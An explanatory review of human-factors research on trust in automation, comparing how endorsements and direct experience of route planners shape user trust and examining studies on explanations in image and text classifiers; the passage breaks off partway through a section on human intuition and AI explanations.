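# When users trust their own experience of an automated system over what others say about it

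## What users can know about a system before its results can be checked

New users of an automated system have usually heard something about it, and they soon see how it behaves. Research on trust in automation, a branch of human factors (the study of how people work with machines), examines how users weigh these two sources and whether their resulting trust is warranted. Users often have to judge the system before anyone can tell them whether its answers are right.

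A driver in an unfamiliar city has rented a car with a route planner she has never used. A colleague has praised it, and the rental company promises the fastest route. When she enters her hotel's address, she can see that the proposed route mostly follows the ring road, but she cannot know whether another would be faster. She still will not know when she arrives, because she will have driven only one of the possible routes. In *On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems*, Schaub, Hipp and colleagues (2012) tested five portable navigation devices on real roads and concluded that the criteria behind a proposed route are often unclear, so drivers have too little information to validate it.

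The colleague's praise and the leaflet are *indirect information*, which is what a user learns about a system from others, including opinions, ratings and claims by its makers. An *endorsement cue* is a short statement of how many other people think well of the system. *Direct experience* is what the driver learns by using the planner herself. It may include *outcome feedback*, which is information on whether the system's answer was right. For a route planner, that would mean comparing her travel time with the times of other routes at the same hour. Without that comparison, she has only *process feedback*, which is what she sees of how the system reaches its answer.

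A finished route is the planner's output, but it counts as process feedback when the viewer can't tell how fast it is. A taxi driver with twenty years in the city can look at the line on the map and judge it nearly as well as if he had timed it. A stranger can see only what sort of roads the planner uses and whether it uses them consistently. De Vries and Midden relied on this in their 2003 study, *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, in which Dutch students planned routes through London without knowing its traffic well enough to tell a fast route from a slow one.

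A stranger may still find a route plausible or implausible. *Face validity* is the degree to which a system's output or process looks sensible to the user, whether or not it is correct. A route that heads for the hotel along wide roads has high face validity for almost anyone, while one that first loops away to the north has low face validity, even if the loop avoids a closed bridge.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

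*Trust* is a user's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal under uncertainty. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review whose terms most later work uses. They describe trust as an attitude and add that the user must be vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The driver, for example, could lose half an hour. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales.

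*Reliance* is what the user does, such as following the system's advice or staking money on it. Trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together, but Lee and See give reasons to distinguish them. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who trust a machine moderately will use it only when they doubt their own ability. Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance in the same way. *Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (de Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) treats both people's ratings and the credits they staked on a route as measures of trust, but the stakes are reliance as defined here.

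*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust and how well the system performs. If the planner finds the fastest route on six trips in ten and the driver expects it to do so on nine, she overtrusts it. If she expects it to do so on three, she trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust. Knowing which source changed her trust does not show whether her calibration improved or worsened. The colleague's praise would improve it if the planner were better than she had assumed and worsen it if the planner were bad. Calibration is also hard to measure from ratings, because a 5 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular success rate. A researcher can therefore show that an endorsement raised people's ratings without being able to tell whether it raised them too far.

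### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into three kinds. *Performance* covers the automation's present and past operation, including its reliability and ability. *Process* covers how it operates, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. *Purpose* covers why its designers developed it and whether the user is using it as they intended. Each source of information available to the driver bears more directly on some of these kinds than on others.

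| What the driver has | Basis it bears on most directly | What she may infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times compared with other routes (outcome feedback) | Performance | The planner has a sound method |
| Routes on the map (process feedback) | Process | The routes will prove fast |
| A colleague's opinion or a user rating | Performance, at second hand | The planner will work for her too |
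| The maker's description | Purpose | The designers chose a method that serves it |

Lee and See point out that trust depends on both what people observe and what they infer from one basis of trust to another. A driver who can judge a system only by the routes it suggests reasons from process to performance, inferring that a route that seems to come from a sensible method will probably be quick. If later observation contradicts the inference, trust suffers. Trust also tends to be steadier when it rests on several bases than when it rests on one.

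Other people's opinions fit the scheme less neatly than the table suggests. The people who rate a system may have had no more outcome feedback than the driver has, so their ratings may not reflect its performance. For example, nine users in ten may be content with a planner because its routes looked reasonable to them. Their endorsement is then based on face validity, and a newcomer who treats it as a track record gives it too much credit.

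Researchers disagree about which basis of trust comes first for a new user. Bonnie Muir, who did some of the earliest experiments on trust in machines, expected it to grow as trust between people does, first from predictable behaviour, then from a sense that the partner is dependable, and finally from faith. These stages correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose. Muir and Moray (1996) tested the idea in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* and found that faith predicted trust best at the start. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for but had seen little of its performance, so their trust rested on purpose.

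That account is reasonable, but the finding behind it is uncertain. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. Dependability was the best predictor of their trust from start to finish. The sample is too small to settle the order of the stages, but the result makes it risky to assume that newcomers trust a machine mainly for what its makers say it is for.

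### Faulty pumps and plausible methods

Operators in the early experiments got plenty of feedback on outcomes. Muir's 1989 doctoral thesis and John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study used simulated pasteurization plants, where a fault could leave the juice visibly too cold or too hot. Lee and Moray's participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. The operators had therefore seen a long run of sound performance before the first fault.

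Trust fell after a fault and came back gradually if the fault passed. Lee and See describe the course of it with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the plant kept behaving as it does now, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest when it is far from T*, and after a time τ it has covered about 63 per cent of the distance. When τ is large, the operator's trust lags behind changes in the plant and is poorly calibrated until it catches up.

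The plant studies also gave evidence that trust affects behaviour. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, combined trust and self-confidence in a time-series model that explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the automatic controllers. The model also included each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, so these figures do not measure the influence of trust alone. Muir and Moray found that trust correlated highly with use of the automation, and that operators monitored it less the more they trusted it.

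Operators in these plants evidently considered how the automation worked as well as what it produced. In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the performance of the whole system. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. However, operators could always see the results, so the experiments could not show what they would base their trust on if they could see only the process.

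De Vries and Midden report that a 1987 study by Woods, Roth and Bennett, outside this line of work, found indications that technicians sometimes base their trust in a system on how it looks for a solution, without knowing whether the solution is right. The observation doesn't show how often technicians do this or how much their trust depends on it, but it suggests that experiences other than blatant errors can also change trust.

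De Vries and Midden proposed that when a route planner keeps avoiding the same district, users suppose there is a reason, such as roadworks or heavy traffic, and this belief makes them more willing to follow its advice. This explanation need not match how the planner actually works, so a repeated pattern could raise trust in a planner whose routes are slow, and the user would have no way of noticing.

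### How an experiment separates hearing from seeing

Good systems tend to behave well and to have good reputations, so in ordinary life it is hard to tell which of the two has led a user to trust a system. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary them independently. De Vries and Midden, for instance, tested all four combinations of majority or minority endorsement by users and consistent or random routes. Because the experimenters assigned the endorsements themselves, a route planner with consistent routes was no more likely to have majority endorsement than one with random routes.

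Participants rate their trust after reading what others think of the system but before using it, and again after using it. Jieun Lee describes a similar division in a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who distinguish trust that people learn beforehand, for example from reputation, from trust that changes during use. Researchers can also use the first rating to check whether what participants read affected their trust. If praise and criticism produce the same trust before use, finding no difference after use would not show that experience outweighed what others said.

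To illustrate how to read the results, suppose that people who have read praise of a system rate their trust in it at 5.5 out of 7 before use and 4.7 after, while people who have read criticism rate it at 3.5 before and 4.3 after.

A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes, ignoring the others. Averaged over both ratings, trust is 5.1 with praise and 3.9 with criticism, so the message has a main effect of 1.2 points. Averaged over both messages, trust is 4.5 both before and after use, so time has no main effect. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that using the system changed nothing.

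An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, the gap between the praise and criticism groups is 2.0 points before use and 0.4 after. The interaction is the difference between those gaps, 1.6 points, and it measures how much experience weakens the effect of what others say.

The remaining gap of 0.4 points could be due to chance, because ratings differ from person to person. Researchers conventionally call an effect significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in fewer than one experiment in twenty. If the standard error of the gap is 0.25, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. This interval includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes 0.8, which would be a good part of the original effect. With four times as many participants, the standard error would halve, the interval would run from about 0.15 to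 0.65, and the same gap would be significant.

A non-significant result therefore does not prove that there is no effect. Experience *overrules* indirect information when no effect of that information on trust can be detected after use. If a smaller effect remains, it is an *attenuation*. Which of the two a study finds depends partly on how many people took part. To support the stronger claim that the effect has practically gone, researchers would have to name in advance the smallest effect they would care about and show that every value in the confidence interval is smaller than that, in either direction. An effect that was significant before use but not afterwards has not necessarily shrunk. Showing that it shrank requires a test of the interaction between the information and the time of measurement, and even a strong interaction does not show whether any effect remains.

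Everyone in experiments of this kind has to use the system, whereas people in everyday life can choose not to, and this difference matters for all the results. Lee and See describe a loop in which people avoid a system they distrust, learn little about what it can do, and so have no reason to trust it more. The loop is strongest for automation such as a pump controller, which operators can observe working only if they hand over control. A driver who has heard only complaints about a planner may leave it switched off and so have no experience to weigh against the complaints.

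## Route planners: others' endorsements against consistent and random routes

In a 2003 experiment, de Vries and Midden had 24 undergraduates act as professional dispatchers. Each student sat alone in a cubicle with a map of London on which the program marked an imaginary car's location and destination. The student had to send the car the quickest possible route. Clicking "Automatic" produced a route on the map, and clicking "Accept" supposedly sent it to the driver.

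Every student used four route planners that looked identical. The experimenters said that each used a different algorithm, but the planners produced routes in only two ways. Two always favoured arterial roads, the large roads that carry a city's through traffic, and the other two picked a route at random from a set of alternatives. Students were told that a majority endorsed one planner of each type and that only a minority endorsed the other.

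Every student rated all four planners, so differences in how generously people rate could not be mistaken for an effect of the endorsement. However, students could easily notice the contrast between endorsements. A student who has read that most people like one planner and few like the next may guess what the experimenters are looking for and rate accordingly, especially before seeing any routes.

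On each trial the students received credits that they could bet on the route. The program supposedly compared the route with a database of real travel information, doubled the stake if the route was faster and took it if the route was slower. The students believed that their total would determine their pay, which was meant to make the task important to them, but everyone got 3 euros. De Vries and Midden report no results for the stakes, so their findings concern trust, not reliance. They also don't say whether the students learned the result of each bet. If the students did, they had a form of outcome feedback as well as the routes to judge by. The 2015 paper by de Vries and colleagues says the same kind of experiment had no outcome feedback, which suggests that the students did not learn the results.

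Before and after using each planner, the students rated their trust in its advice from 1 ("very little") to 7 ("very much"). De Vries and Midden expected that students who saw routes following a visible rule would learn something about the planner and base their trust on that instead of the endorsement. If the routes were random, the students would learn no such thing and would have to rely on what they had read.

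### The ratings before and after use

An F value is the variation associated with a factor divided by the variation expected from chance alone. A value near 1 gives no evidence of an effect, and in an experiment of this size, a value above about 4.2 is statistically significant.

| Comparison in the 2003 experiment | F | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|
| All planners, before use: majority or minority endorsement | 73.8 | Higher with a majority |
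| All planners, after use: majority or minority endorsement | 5.1 | Higher with a majority |
| Consistent or random routes | 7.8 | Higher with consistent routes |
| Consistent routes: endorsement, both ratings together | 27.9 | Higher with a majority |
| Consistent routes: before or after use | below 1 | No detectable change on average |
| Consistent routes: interaction of endorsement and time | 25.5 | The effect of endorsement shrank |
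| Random routes: endorsement, both ratings together | 25.7 | Higher with a majority |
| Random routes: before or after use | 9.1 | Lower after use |
| Random routes: interaction of endorsement and time | 2.9 | No detectable shrinkage |

Endorsement had a very large effect on the first ratings, when the students had no other information about the planners. Its average effect was much smaller by the second ratings, and the separate analyses suggest that most of this decrease came from the planners with consistent routes. Trust in the planners with random routes fell during use, but students still trusted the ones endorsed by a majority more than the others.

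For the consistent planners, the interaction was strong but time had no overall effect, so trust in the planners with majority endorsement must have fallen about as much as trust in those with minority endorsement rose. This helps to settle a discrepancy in the paper. De Vries and Midden write in the abstract that consistent routes weakened the effect of negative endorsement, but in the discussion they write that both positive and negative endorsement had less effect. The discussion fits the data better, because the average rating would have risen if only the effect of negative endorsement had weakened, and it did not rise.

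De Vries and Midden conclude that, with consistent routes, endorsement had an effect only before use. However, the test they cite is the interaction, which shows only that the effect shrank, and they do not separately test the second ratings for the consistent planners. "Overruled" fairly describes what they believe they found, and the size of the interaction makes it plausible, but the published figures establish only that the effect became much weaker.

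The comparison between consistent and random routes has a similar gap, because de Vries and Midden do not report a test of whether the interaction differed between them. A significant interaction in one analysis and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that difference. The square roots of the F values, 25.5 and 2.9, put the shrinkage at roughly 5.0 standard errors with consistent routes and 1.7 with random ones. If the two estimates were independent and equally precise, the difference between them would be about 2.4 standard errors. It would probably have been significant, though by a narrower margin than the two F values might suggest.

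The reported degrees of freedom also don't match the sample size. In an experiment where everyone goes through all conditions, the error degrees of freedom for such tests (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation) should be one less than the number of people, or 23 for the 24 students here. De Vries and Midden report 23 only for the last test in the table and 31 for all the others, which would fit 32 students. Either more people took part than the paper reports or most of the degrees of freedom are wrong, and nothing else in the paper shows which. The error does not change whether any result is significant, because an F of 5.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.03 with either number, and an F of 2.9 to about 0.10. It is still a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact values.

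### The Heuristic-Systematic Model

De Vries and Midden interpret their results with the *Heuristic-Systematic Model*, a theory of persuasion that the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken published in 1980. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, distinguish two ways of reaching a judgement. In *heuristic processing*, people notice a simple cue and apply a learned rule of thumb, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". In *systematic processing*, they examine all the available information carefully, which takes effort, time and some knowledge of the subject. An endorsement encourages heuristic processing, whereas people need systematic processing to work out what a planner is doing from a series of routes.

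According to the model, people prefer the easier way only as long as it leaves them confident enough. The level of confidence a person wants is the *sufficiency threshold*. If the driver with the rented car wants to be 80 per cent sure that the planner is good, and a favourable user rating makes her 60 per cent sure, the 20-point gap gives her a reason to look at the routes. If she is in no hurry and would settle for 60 per cent, she has no such reason. Anything that raises the threshold, such as having money at stake, or lowers current confidence makes careful examination more likely, provided the person is capable of it.

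In Chaiken's first experiment with the model, undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who praised or disparaged undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as replacing semesters with trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were swayed by the number of arguments but not by how likeable the administrator was. The reverse was true of students who expected to discuss something else.

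In the model, however, the two ways of thinking can occur together. Someone who examines the evidence has usually noticed the cue too, and the model makes three predictions about what happens then. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested all three in one experiment. Participants read a favourable description of a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100. It came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible magazine, or from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed that their opinion would carry weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area. The others believed neither, and relied only on the source.

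In *attenuation*, people take the task seriously and find that the content contradicts the cue, so the content should reduce or cancel the cue's effect. Participants who thought their opinion mattered did judge the machine by the arguments alone when *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments or Kmart gave strong ones.

*Additivity* applies when the cue and the content support the same judgement. Each should then affect the judgement separately, as they did when a credible source gave strong arguments or a dubious source gave weak ones.

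*Bias* applies when the content is ambiguous, so the cue should influence how people interpret it. Participants who read the mixed arguments had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports*, and those thoughts in turn affected their attitudes.

Other experiments used cues closer to an endorsement. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) told participants what other people thought, then gave them a message that agreed or disagreed with this consensus. Participants with an important task examined the message closely in either case, while those with an unimportant task did so only when it disagreed with the consensus. A driver who has read bad reviews of a route planner and then sees sensible routes might therefore examine the routes more closely than a driver whose routes match the reviews.

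Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe a 1998 study by Darke and colleagues, who told college students that 80 per cent of their fellow students supported or opposed comprehensive exams. Some were told the figure came from a poll of 10 students, and others that it came from a poll of 1,000. Students whom the policy would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while both polls swayed unaffected students equally. But even among the affected students, the reported consensus biased their thoughts about the exams.

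### How well the model fits the route planners

De Vries and Midden count the consistent routes as a case of attenuation. The students had credits at stake, so they examined the routes, noticed the regularity and based their trust on it. But attenuation requires a contradiction, and it is unclear what a series of main roads would contradict. If regular routes count in a planner's favour, they contradict a minority endorsement but agree with a majority one. The model would then predict that the minority-endorsed planner catches up while the majority-endorsed one keeps or improves its high rating, but the majority-endorsed planner's rating fell.

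The researchers answer that consistent routes suggested an intermediate level of trust, lower than a majority endorsement had led students to expect and higher than a minority endorsement had. If so, the routes contradicted both endorsements. But the researchers inferred this from the same ratings it is meant to explain. A fifth planner, with consistent routes and no endorsement, could have shown how much students would trust a planner based on its routes alone.

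Their account of the random routes is weaker. They argue that these routes gave students no definite information and that students used the endorsement to make sense of them. The routes and the endorsement could therefore reasonably count as congruent, they argue, which makes the result a case of additivity. However, trust fell when students saw random routes, so students apparently did learn something unfavourable about the planner from them. That contradicts the majority's endorsement, and the model predicts attenuation when there is a contradiction.

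Using a cue to interpret unclear evidence is almost exactly what the model means by bias. Under additivity, a student would mark an erratic planner down by the same amount whoever endorsed it. Under bias, the student might interpret a popular planner's erratic routes as clever adjustments to traffic and an unpopular planner's as confusion. In either case, the popular planner would score higher in the second ratings. Chaiken and Maheswaran could distinguish additivity from bias because they asked participants to list their thoughts and traced part of the source's influence through those thoughts, but De Vries and Midden collected no such data.

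A much simpler account, which does not distinguish between two ways of thinking, also reproduces the pattern in the 2003 data. Suppose that students base their trust ratings on a weighted average of the endorsement and the routes, and give the routes more weight when they see a pattern in them. In an invented example, a majority endorsement alone would produce a rating of 5.5 and a minority endorsement 3.5. If consistent routes alone would produce 4.5 and get nine tenths of the weight, the ratings after use are 4.6 and 4.4, so the gap nearly closes and the average stays the same. If random routes alone would produce 3.5 and get three tenths of the weight, the ratings are 4.9 and 3.5, so the average falls and a large gap remains.

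The Heuristic-Systematic Model also predicts that motivation matters, so people with little at stake should rely on the endorsement even when the routes are consistent. The 2003 experiment could not test this because it gave everybody the same stakes. De Vries and Midden acknowledge that their data are insufficient to validate the model for trust in systems, and they name the role of motivation as an important next step. For now, the model is more useful for raising questions about the route planners than for explaining the results.

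### What others say and how many of them say it

An endorsement cue shows only how many people endorse something. Real recommendations also have content, and a user may care more about what reviewers say than about how many agree. De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, tested both factors. In their first experiment, participants received a positive or negative evaluation of a route planner and were told whether a majority or a minority shared that opinion. Positive evaluations raised trust and negative ones lowered it, but the size of the group sharing the opinion had no detectable effect.

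The experimenters also measured reliance through *control allocation*, the choice between planning a route by hand and leaving it to the planner. The evaluations changed trust but did not affect this choice. A person switches modes only after crossing a threshold, so trust can change without many people switching. Lee and See stress that the choice also depends on how well people think they can do the job themselves. A shift in trust ratings after reading a review therefore does not guarantee any change in what people do.

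In the second experiment the participants did not see any routes, and the researchers concentrated on the head count. Now it affected both trust and the choice of mode. De Vries and Midden offer an explanation for the difference: in the first experiment, the routes on the screen gave people information about the planner that interfered with the head count, even though nobody told them whether the routes were good. It was in part this suspicion, that merely seeing a system work can displace what others think of it, that the London experiment addressed more directly. (The London experiment appeared in print first.)

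The suspicion is reasonable, but the two experiments differ in more than the display of routes. Because the second focused solely on the head count, it also gave participants no favourable and unfavourable evaluations to compare. Under the Heuristic-Systematic Model, this could matter just as much. People with a substantive evaluation to consider may ignore how many others agree with it, just as Chaiken's motivated students ignored the administrator's charm. If so, one kind of indirect information displaced another, and direct experience had little to do with it. To decide between the explanations, a researcher would have to run one experiment that varied only whether participants saw the routes.

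Even so, the second experiment shows that when users have no experience of a system and have been given no arguments about it, just telling them how many people approve of it is enough to change whether they use it. The 2003 trust ratings could not show this.

### The 2015 studies

Twelve years after the London paper, de Vries and colleagues reported three experiments with a route planner and a combined analysis of all three. They varied endorsement cues and process feedback, which is what participants saw of the planner at work, and measured the results with ratings and staked credits. In Study 1, the strength of the endorsement's effect depended on the process feedback. In Study 2, only consistent process feedback overrode the endorsement. Study 3 varied face validity. The combined analysis confirmed the findings of the separate studies.

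Study 2 may well be the London experiment. Both tested endorsement against consistent and random routes, had participants stake credits, and produced the same result. They also share some authors, and the 2003 version was a workshop paper, which researchers often expand into a journal article. No statement by the authors confirms this or rules it out. Unless different people took part, it is safer to count the two as one result published twice. *Antecedents of system trust* (2007), a book chapter on cues and process feedback, belongs to the same line of research and is not separate confirmation either.

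There is less evidence here than the number of publications suggests. Study 1 supports the general idea that an endorsement's influence depends on what people see for themselves. Study 2 is the main evidence for the more specific claim that seeing consistent routes outweighs an endorsement but seeing random ones does not, and Study 3 may add some support. The overall analysis makes the estimates more precise, but it uses the same participants, so it is not a fourth experiment. One small group of researchers did all of this work, using one kind of task.

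The staked credits are the most valuable addition because they add a measure of reliance. In the 2008 result, ratings changed but the choice of mode did not, so stakes and ratings may not always agree.

### Consistency is not accuracy

Students trusted the planners with consistent routes more than those with random routes, but the experiment cannot establish whether they were right to do so. A planner is *consistent* if its routes follow a recognisable rule and *accurate* if they are the fastest. The students could see the rule but not how fast the routes were, and de Vries and Midden do not report the speeds.

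The students' preference for the consistent planner could have been wrong. Suppose every trip has four possible routes, and traffic is so heavy that the arterial road is fastest on only one trip in ten. The consistent planner is then right 10 per cent of the time, while the random planner, which picks one of the four routes at random, is right 25 per cent of the time. Users who prefer the consistent planner have chosen the worse of two poor planners, and they may become surer of their choice as they see more of its routes. The same preference would be correct on a quiet Sunday morning, when the arterial road might be fastest nine times in ten. The students could not tell from their screens which of these situations they were in.

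The students' reasoning was not foolish, though. If a planner proposes different routes for the same trip under the same conditions, they cannot all be the fastest, so it must be wrong some of the time. Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with measurement in psychology, has a formula for a closely related point:

validity ≤ √reliability

Here reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated, and validity is its correlation with what it should measure. A test with a reliability of 0.49 cannot have a validity above 0.7, while a perfectly reliable test can have any validity up to 1, including zero. Inconsistency therefore limits how accurate a test can be, but consistency does not show that it is accurate. The students had some reason for rating a random planner lower, but much less reason for trusting a consistent one.

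Even the case against irregular routes is weaker than it looks. The trips in the experiment had different starting points and destinations, and a planner that takes account of traffic will send one car along the main road and the next through side streets. To someone who can't see the traffic, this may look random, while a planner that ignores traffic and always picks the largest road looks orderly. People who favour planners that look consistent may therefore prefer the cruder system because its method is simple enough to recognise.

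Users with some knowledge of the subject are better placed to judge an adviser. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), a series of experiments on how people choose between advisers, builds on the idea that people without feedback can learn to prefer accurate advisers because these agree with them more often. That helps only if their own judgement is better than chance, and the Dutch students had almost no ability to judge London traffic. The limits of the method appeared when participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who simply agreed with them often. On questions about the dates of events, participants chose the accurate adviser about 83 per cent of the time with feedback and about 49 per cent of the time without it, which is no better than chance.

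The Trustworthiness Assessment Model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive, which they infer from cues. Their accuracy depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether they detect and use those cues well. In the London experiment, a regular pattern of routes was available, and the ratings suggest that students detected and used it. But nobody established whether the pattern was relevant, that is, whether regular routes were faster than irregular ones. People who detect a cue and use it well can still be misled if it has little to do with what they want to know.

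How much giving up the endorsement hurt the students' calibration depends on who gave it. If the people who supposedly liked or disliked a planner were London taxi drivers, students who abandoned their verdict after watching a few main roads light up on a map replaced good information with poor information, and their calibration got worse. If the endorsers were tourists who had looked at the same map, the students lost little. What the students saw was not evidence of speed, so the result does not show that evidence prevailed over hearsay.

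Recent studies suggest that users of AI tools face much the same situation, though the studies don't test the effect itself. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), experienced users of a tool for analysing social media told interviewers that consistent, correct output had made them more confident over time, and one also mentioned recommendations from trusted individuals. Users can easily mention consistency and correctness together, but they can observe only the consistency unless they check the output.

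In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried a system that helps to write systematic literature reviews, then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. The average rating was 3.02 on a five-point scale, and 22 people, about 35 per cent, gave a 4 or 5. As with the students in front of the map of London, we cannot tell from the ratings alone how far their trust was deserved.

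## Output and explanations that look right: the effect of face validity

A route planner that sends every car round the northern edge of the city is consistent, and anyone can recognise its rule, but few people would think the rule a good one. Another planner might choose a different kind of route each time, and every route might look reasonable. In Study 3 of their 2015 paper, de Vries and colleagues found that people trusted a planner more when its process feedback had high face validity, meaning that it looked sensible. The effects of consistent and inconsistent feedback largely remained whether or not the feedback looked sensible.

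In the London experiment, the consistent planners favoured arterial roads, which most people would consider a sensible way to cross a city. The students may therefore have trusted these planners because their routes looked good, not because they were consistent. Plausibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the effect of consistency largely remained once the researchers took plausibility into account.

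Consistency and plausibility affect trust separately if neither changes the effect of the other. In an invented example, trust is 3.0 for random and implausible routes, 3.8 for consistent but implausible ones, 3.6 for random but plausible ones and 4.4 for routes that are both consistent and plausible. Consistency adds 0.8 points whether or not the routes are plausible, and plausibility adds 0.6 whether or not they are consistent. The word "largely" allows for some interaction in the real data.

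Consistency and plausibility also differ as evidence. A user can judge whether a planner's first route is plausible, but needs several routes to judge whether the planner is consistent. A planner that gives different answers to the same question must sometimes be wrong, but one whose answers look odd may be right every time. How much a user should distrust an odd-looking answer depends on what the user knows.

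### Explanations that make no sense to the user

People can think less of a system if its process seems implausible, even when they can check every answer. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, asked 60 students to review 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see whether each label was right. The labels were 95 per cent accurate in half of the conditions and 70 per cent accurate in the others.

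Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes that supposedly marked the parts of the picture the classifier had used to make its decision. "Strong" explanations marked features that people would use, such as ears and snouts, while "weak" ones marked background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which ones made sense. Each student saw one kind of explanation, or none, at one level of accuracy, so each of the six conditions had about ten people.

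The students then predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new, unlabelled pictures. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. By both measures, students who had seen weak explanations underestimated the system. The type of explanation accounted for about 28 per cent of the variance in error for the picture-by-picture predictions (F = 12.3) and 13 per cent for the direct estimates (F = 4.5).

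The direct estimates are easier to interpret than the predictions for individual pictures. Someone who knows that a system is right 70 per cent of the time, but not which pictures it is likely to get wrong, should predict success on every picture, and would then appear to believe that it is always right.

Strong explanations did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without explanations. An explanation that looks wrong may therefore lower perceived accuracy more than one that looks right raises it, although a modest gain could easily go undetected in groups this small. The result of Study 3 is compatible with this asymmetry because it shows only a difference between high and low face validity, not which of them changed trust.

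The students gave percentages, so their estimates can be compared with the classifier's actual accuracy. Students without explanations estimated it fairly well, and weak explanations made the estimates worse. But the doubts these explanations raised were not necessarily unreasonable. A classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn behind them may do well on 40 pictures and then fail on a dog lying on a sofa. The students had no need to worry about this because the new pictures came from the same collection, but outside a laboratory it is a good reason to care how a system reaches its answers.

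Nourani and colleagues point out that a meaningless explanation can still be truthful. If the classifier uses the lawn, a box around the lawn accurately shows its method. Users who prefer a box around the ears are judging how closely the classifier's method resembles their own.

### Faithful explanations and sensible ones

*Fidelity* is how truthfully an explanation represents the model behind an answer. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both fidelity and accuracy in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled the same tweets again with help from a classifier that was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. The researchers made the worst classifier by training the best one on reversed labels.

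Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that most influenced the classifier, and unfaithful ones marked words at random. To check the difference, the researchers reduced each tweet to its highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. With faithful highlights, the classifiers gave the same label as before at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 77 per cent for random words.

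The 286 participants with valid data then answered a 19-item questionnaire on trust, with these average scores:

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76 per cent | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 per cent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues found that a model's accuracy affected users' trust more than the fidelity of its explanations did, and that no explanation raised trust. They had some reason to expect that explanations would raise it. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one, as long as the request was small.

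However, the comparison between accuracy and fidelity depends heavily on the classifier that was nearly always wrong. Without highlights, trust was 0.4 points lower for the 76 per cent classifier than for the 97 per cent one. Replacing faithful highlights with random ones lowered trust in the 76 per cent classifier by the same amount. Accuracy had the larger effect over the full range that the researchers chose, but it may not outweigh fidelity in a choice between two ordinary products.

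Users also can see only whether the highlighted words look like reasons for calling a tweet offensive, not whether the highlights are faithful. Fidelity can therefore affect their trust only if faithful highlights happen to look more sensible than random ones. The experiment didn't include explanations that looked sensible but were untrue, and Papenmeier and colleagues name this as a question for future research. The question became much more practical once language models could write fluent explanations for any answer.

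The participants' behaviour did not match their ratings. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97 per cent classifier, this happened in 36 per cent of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17 per cent with random ones and 6 per cent with none. The people who reported the most trust were therefore misled least often. A classifier this accurate gave each participant only one chance to be misled, and the researchers call the results of this measure ambiguous. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about inferring reliance from a questionnaire.

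### What users compare an explanation with

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud to find out how people use explanations. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. The other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies. All 26 first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases with an AI prediction that was right in 10 of them.

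Each participant worked with two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations showed how much each detail or word contributed to the prediction. Example-based explanations showed two similar people, the AI's predictions for them, and the true answers.

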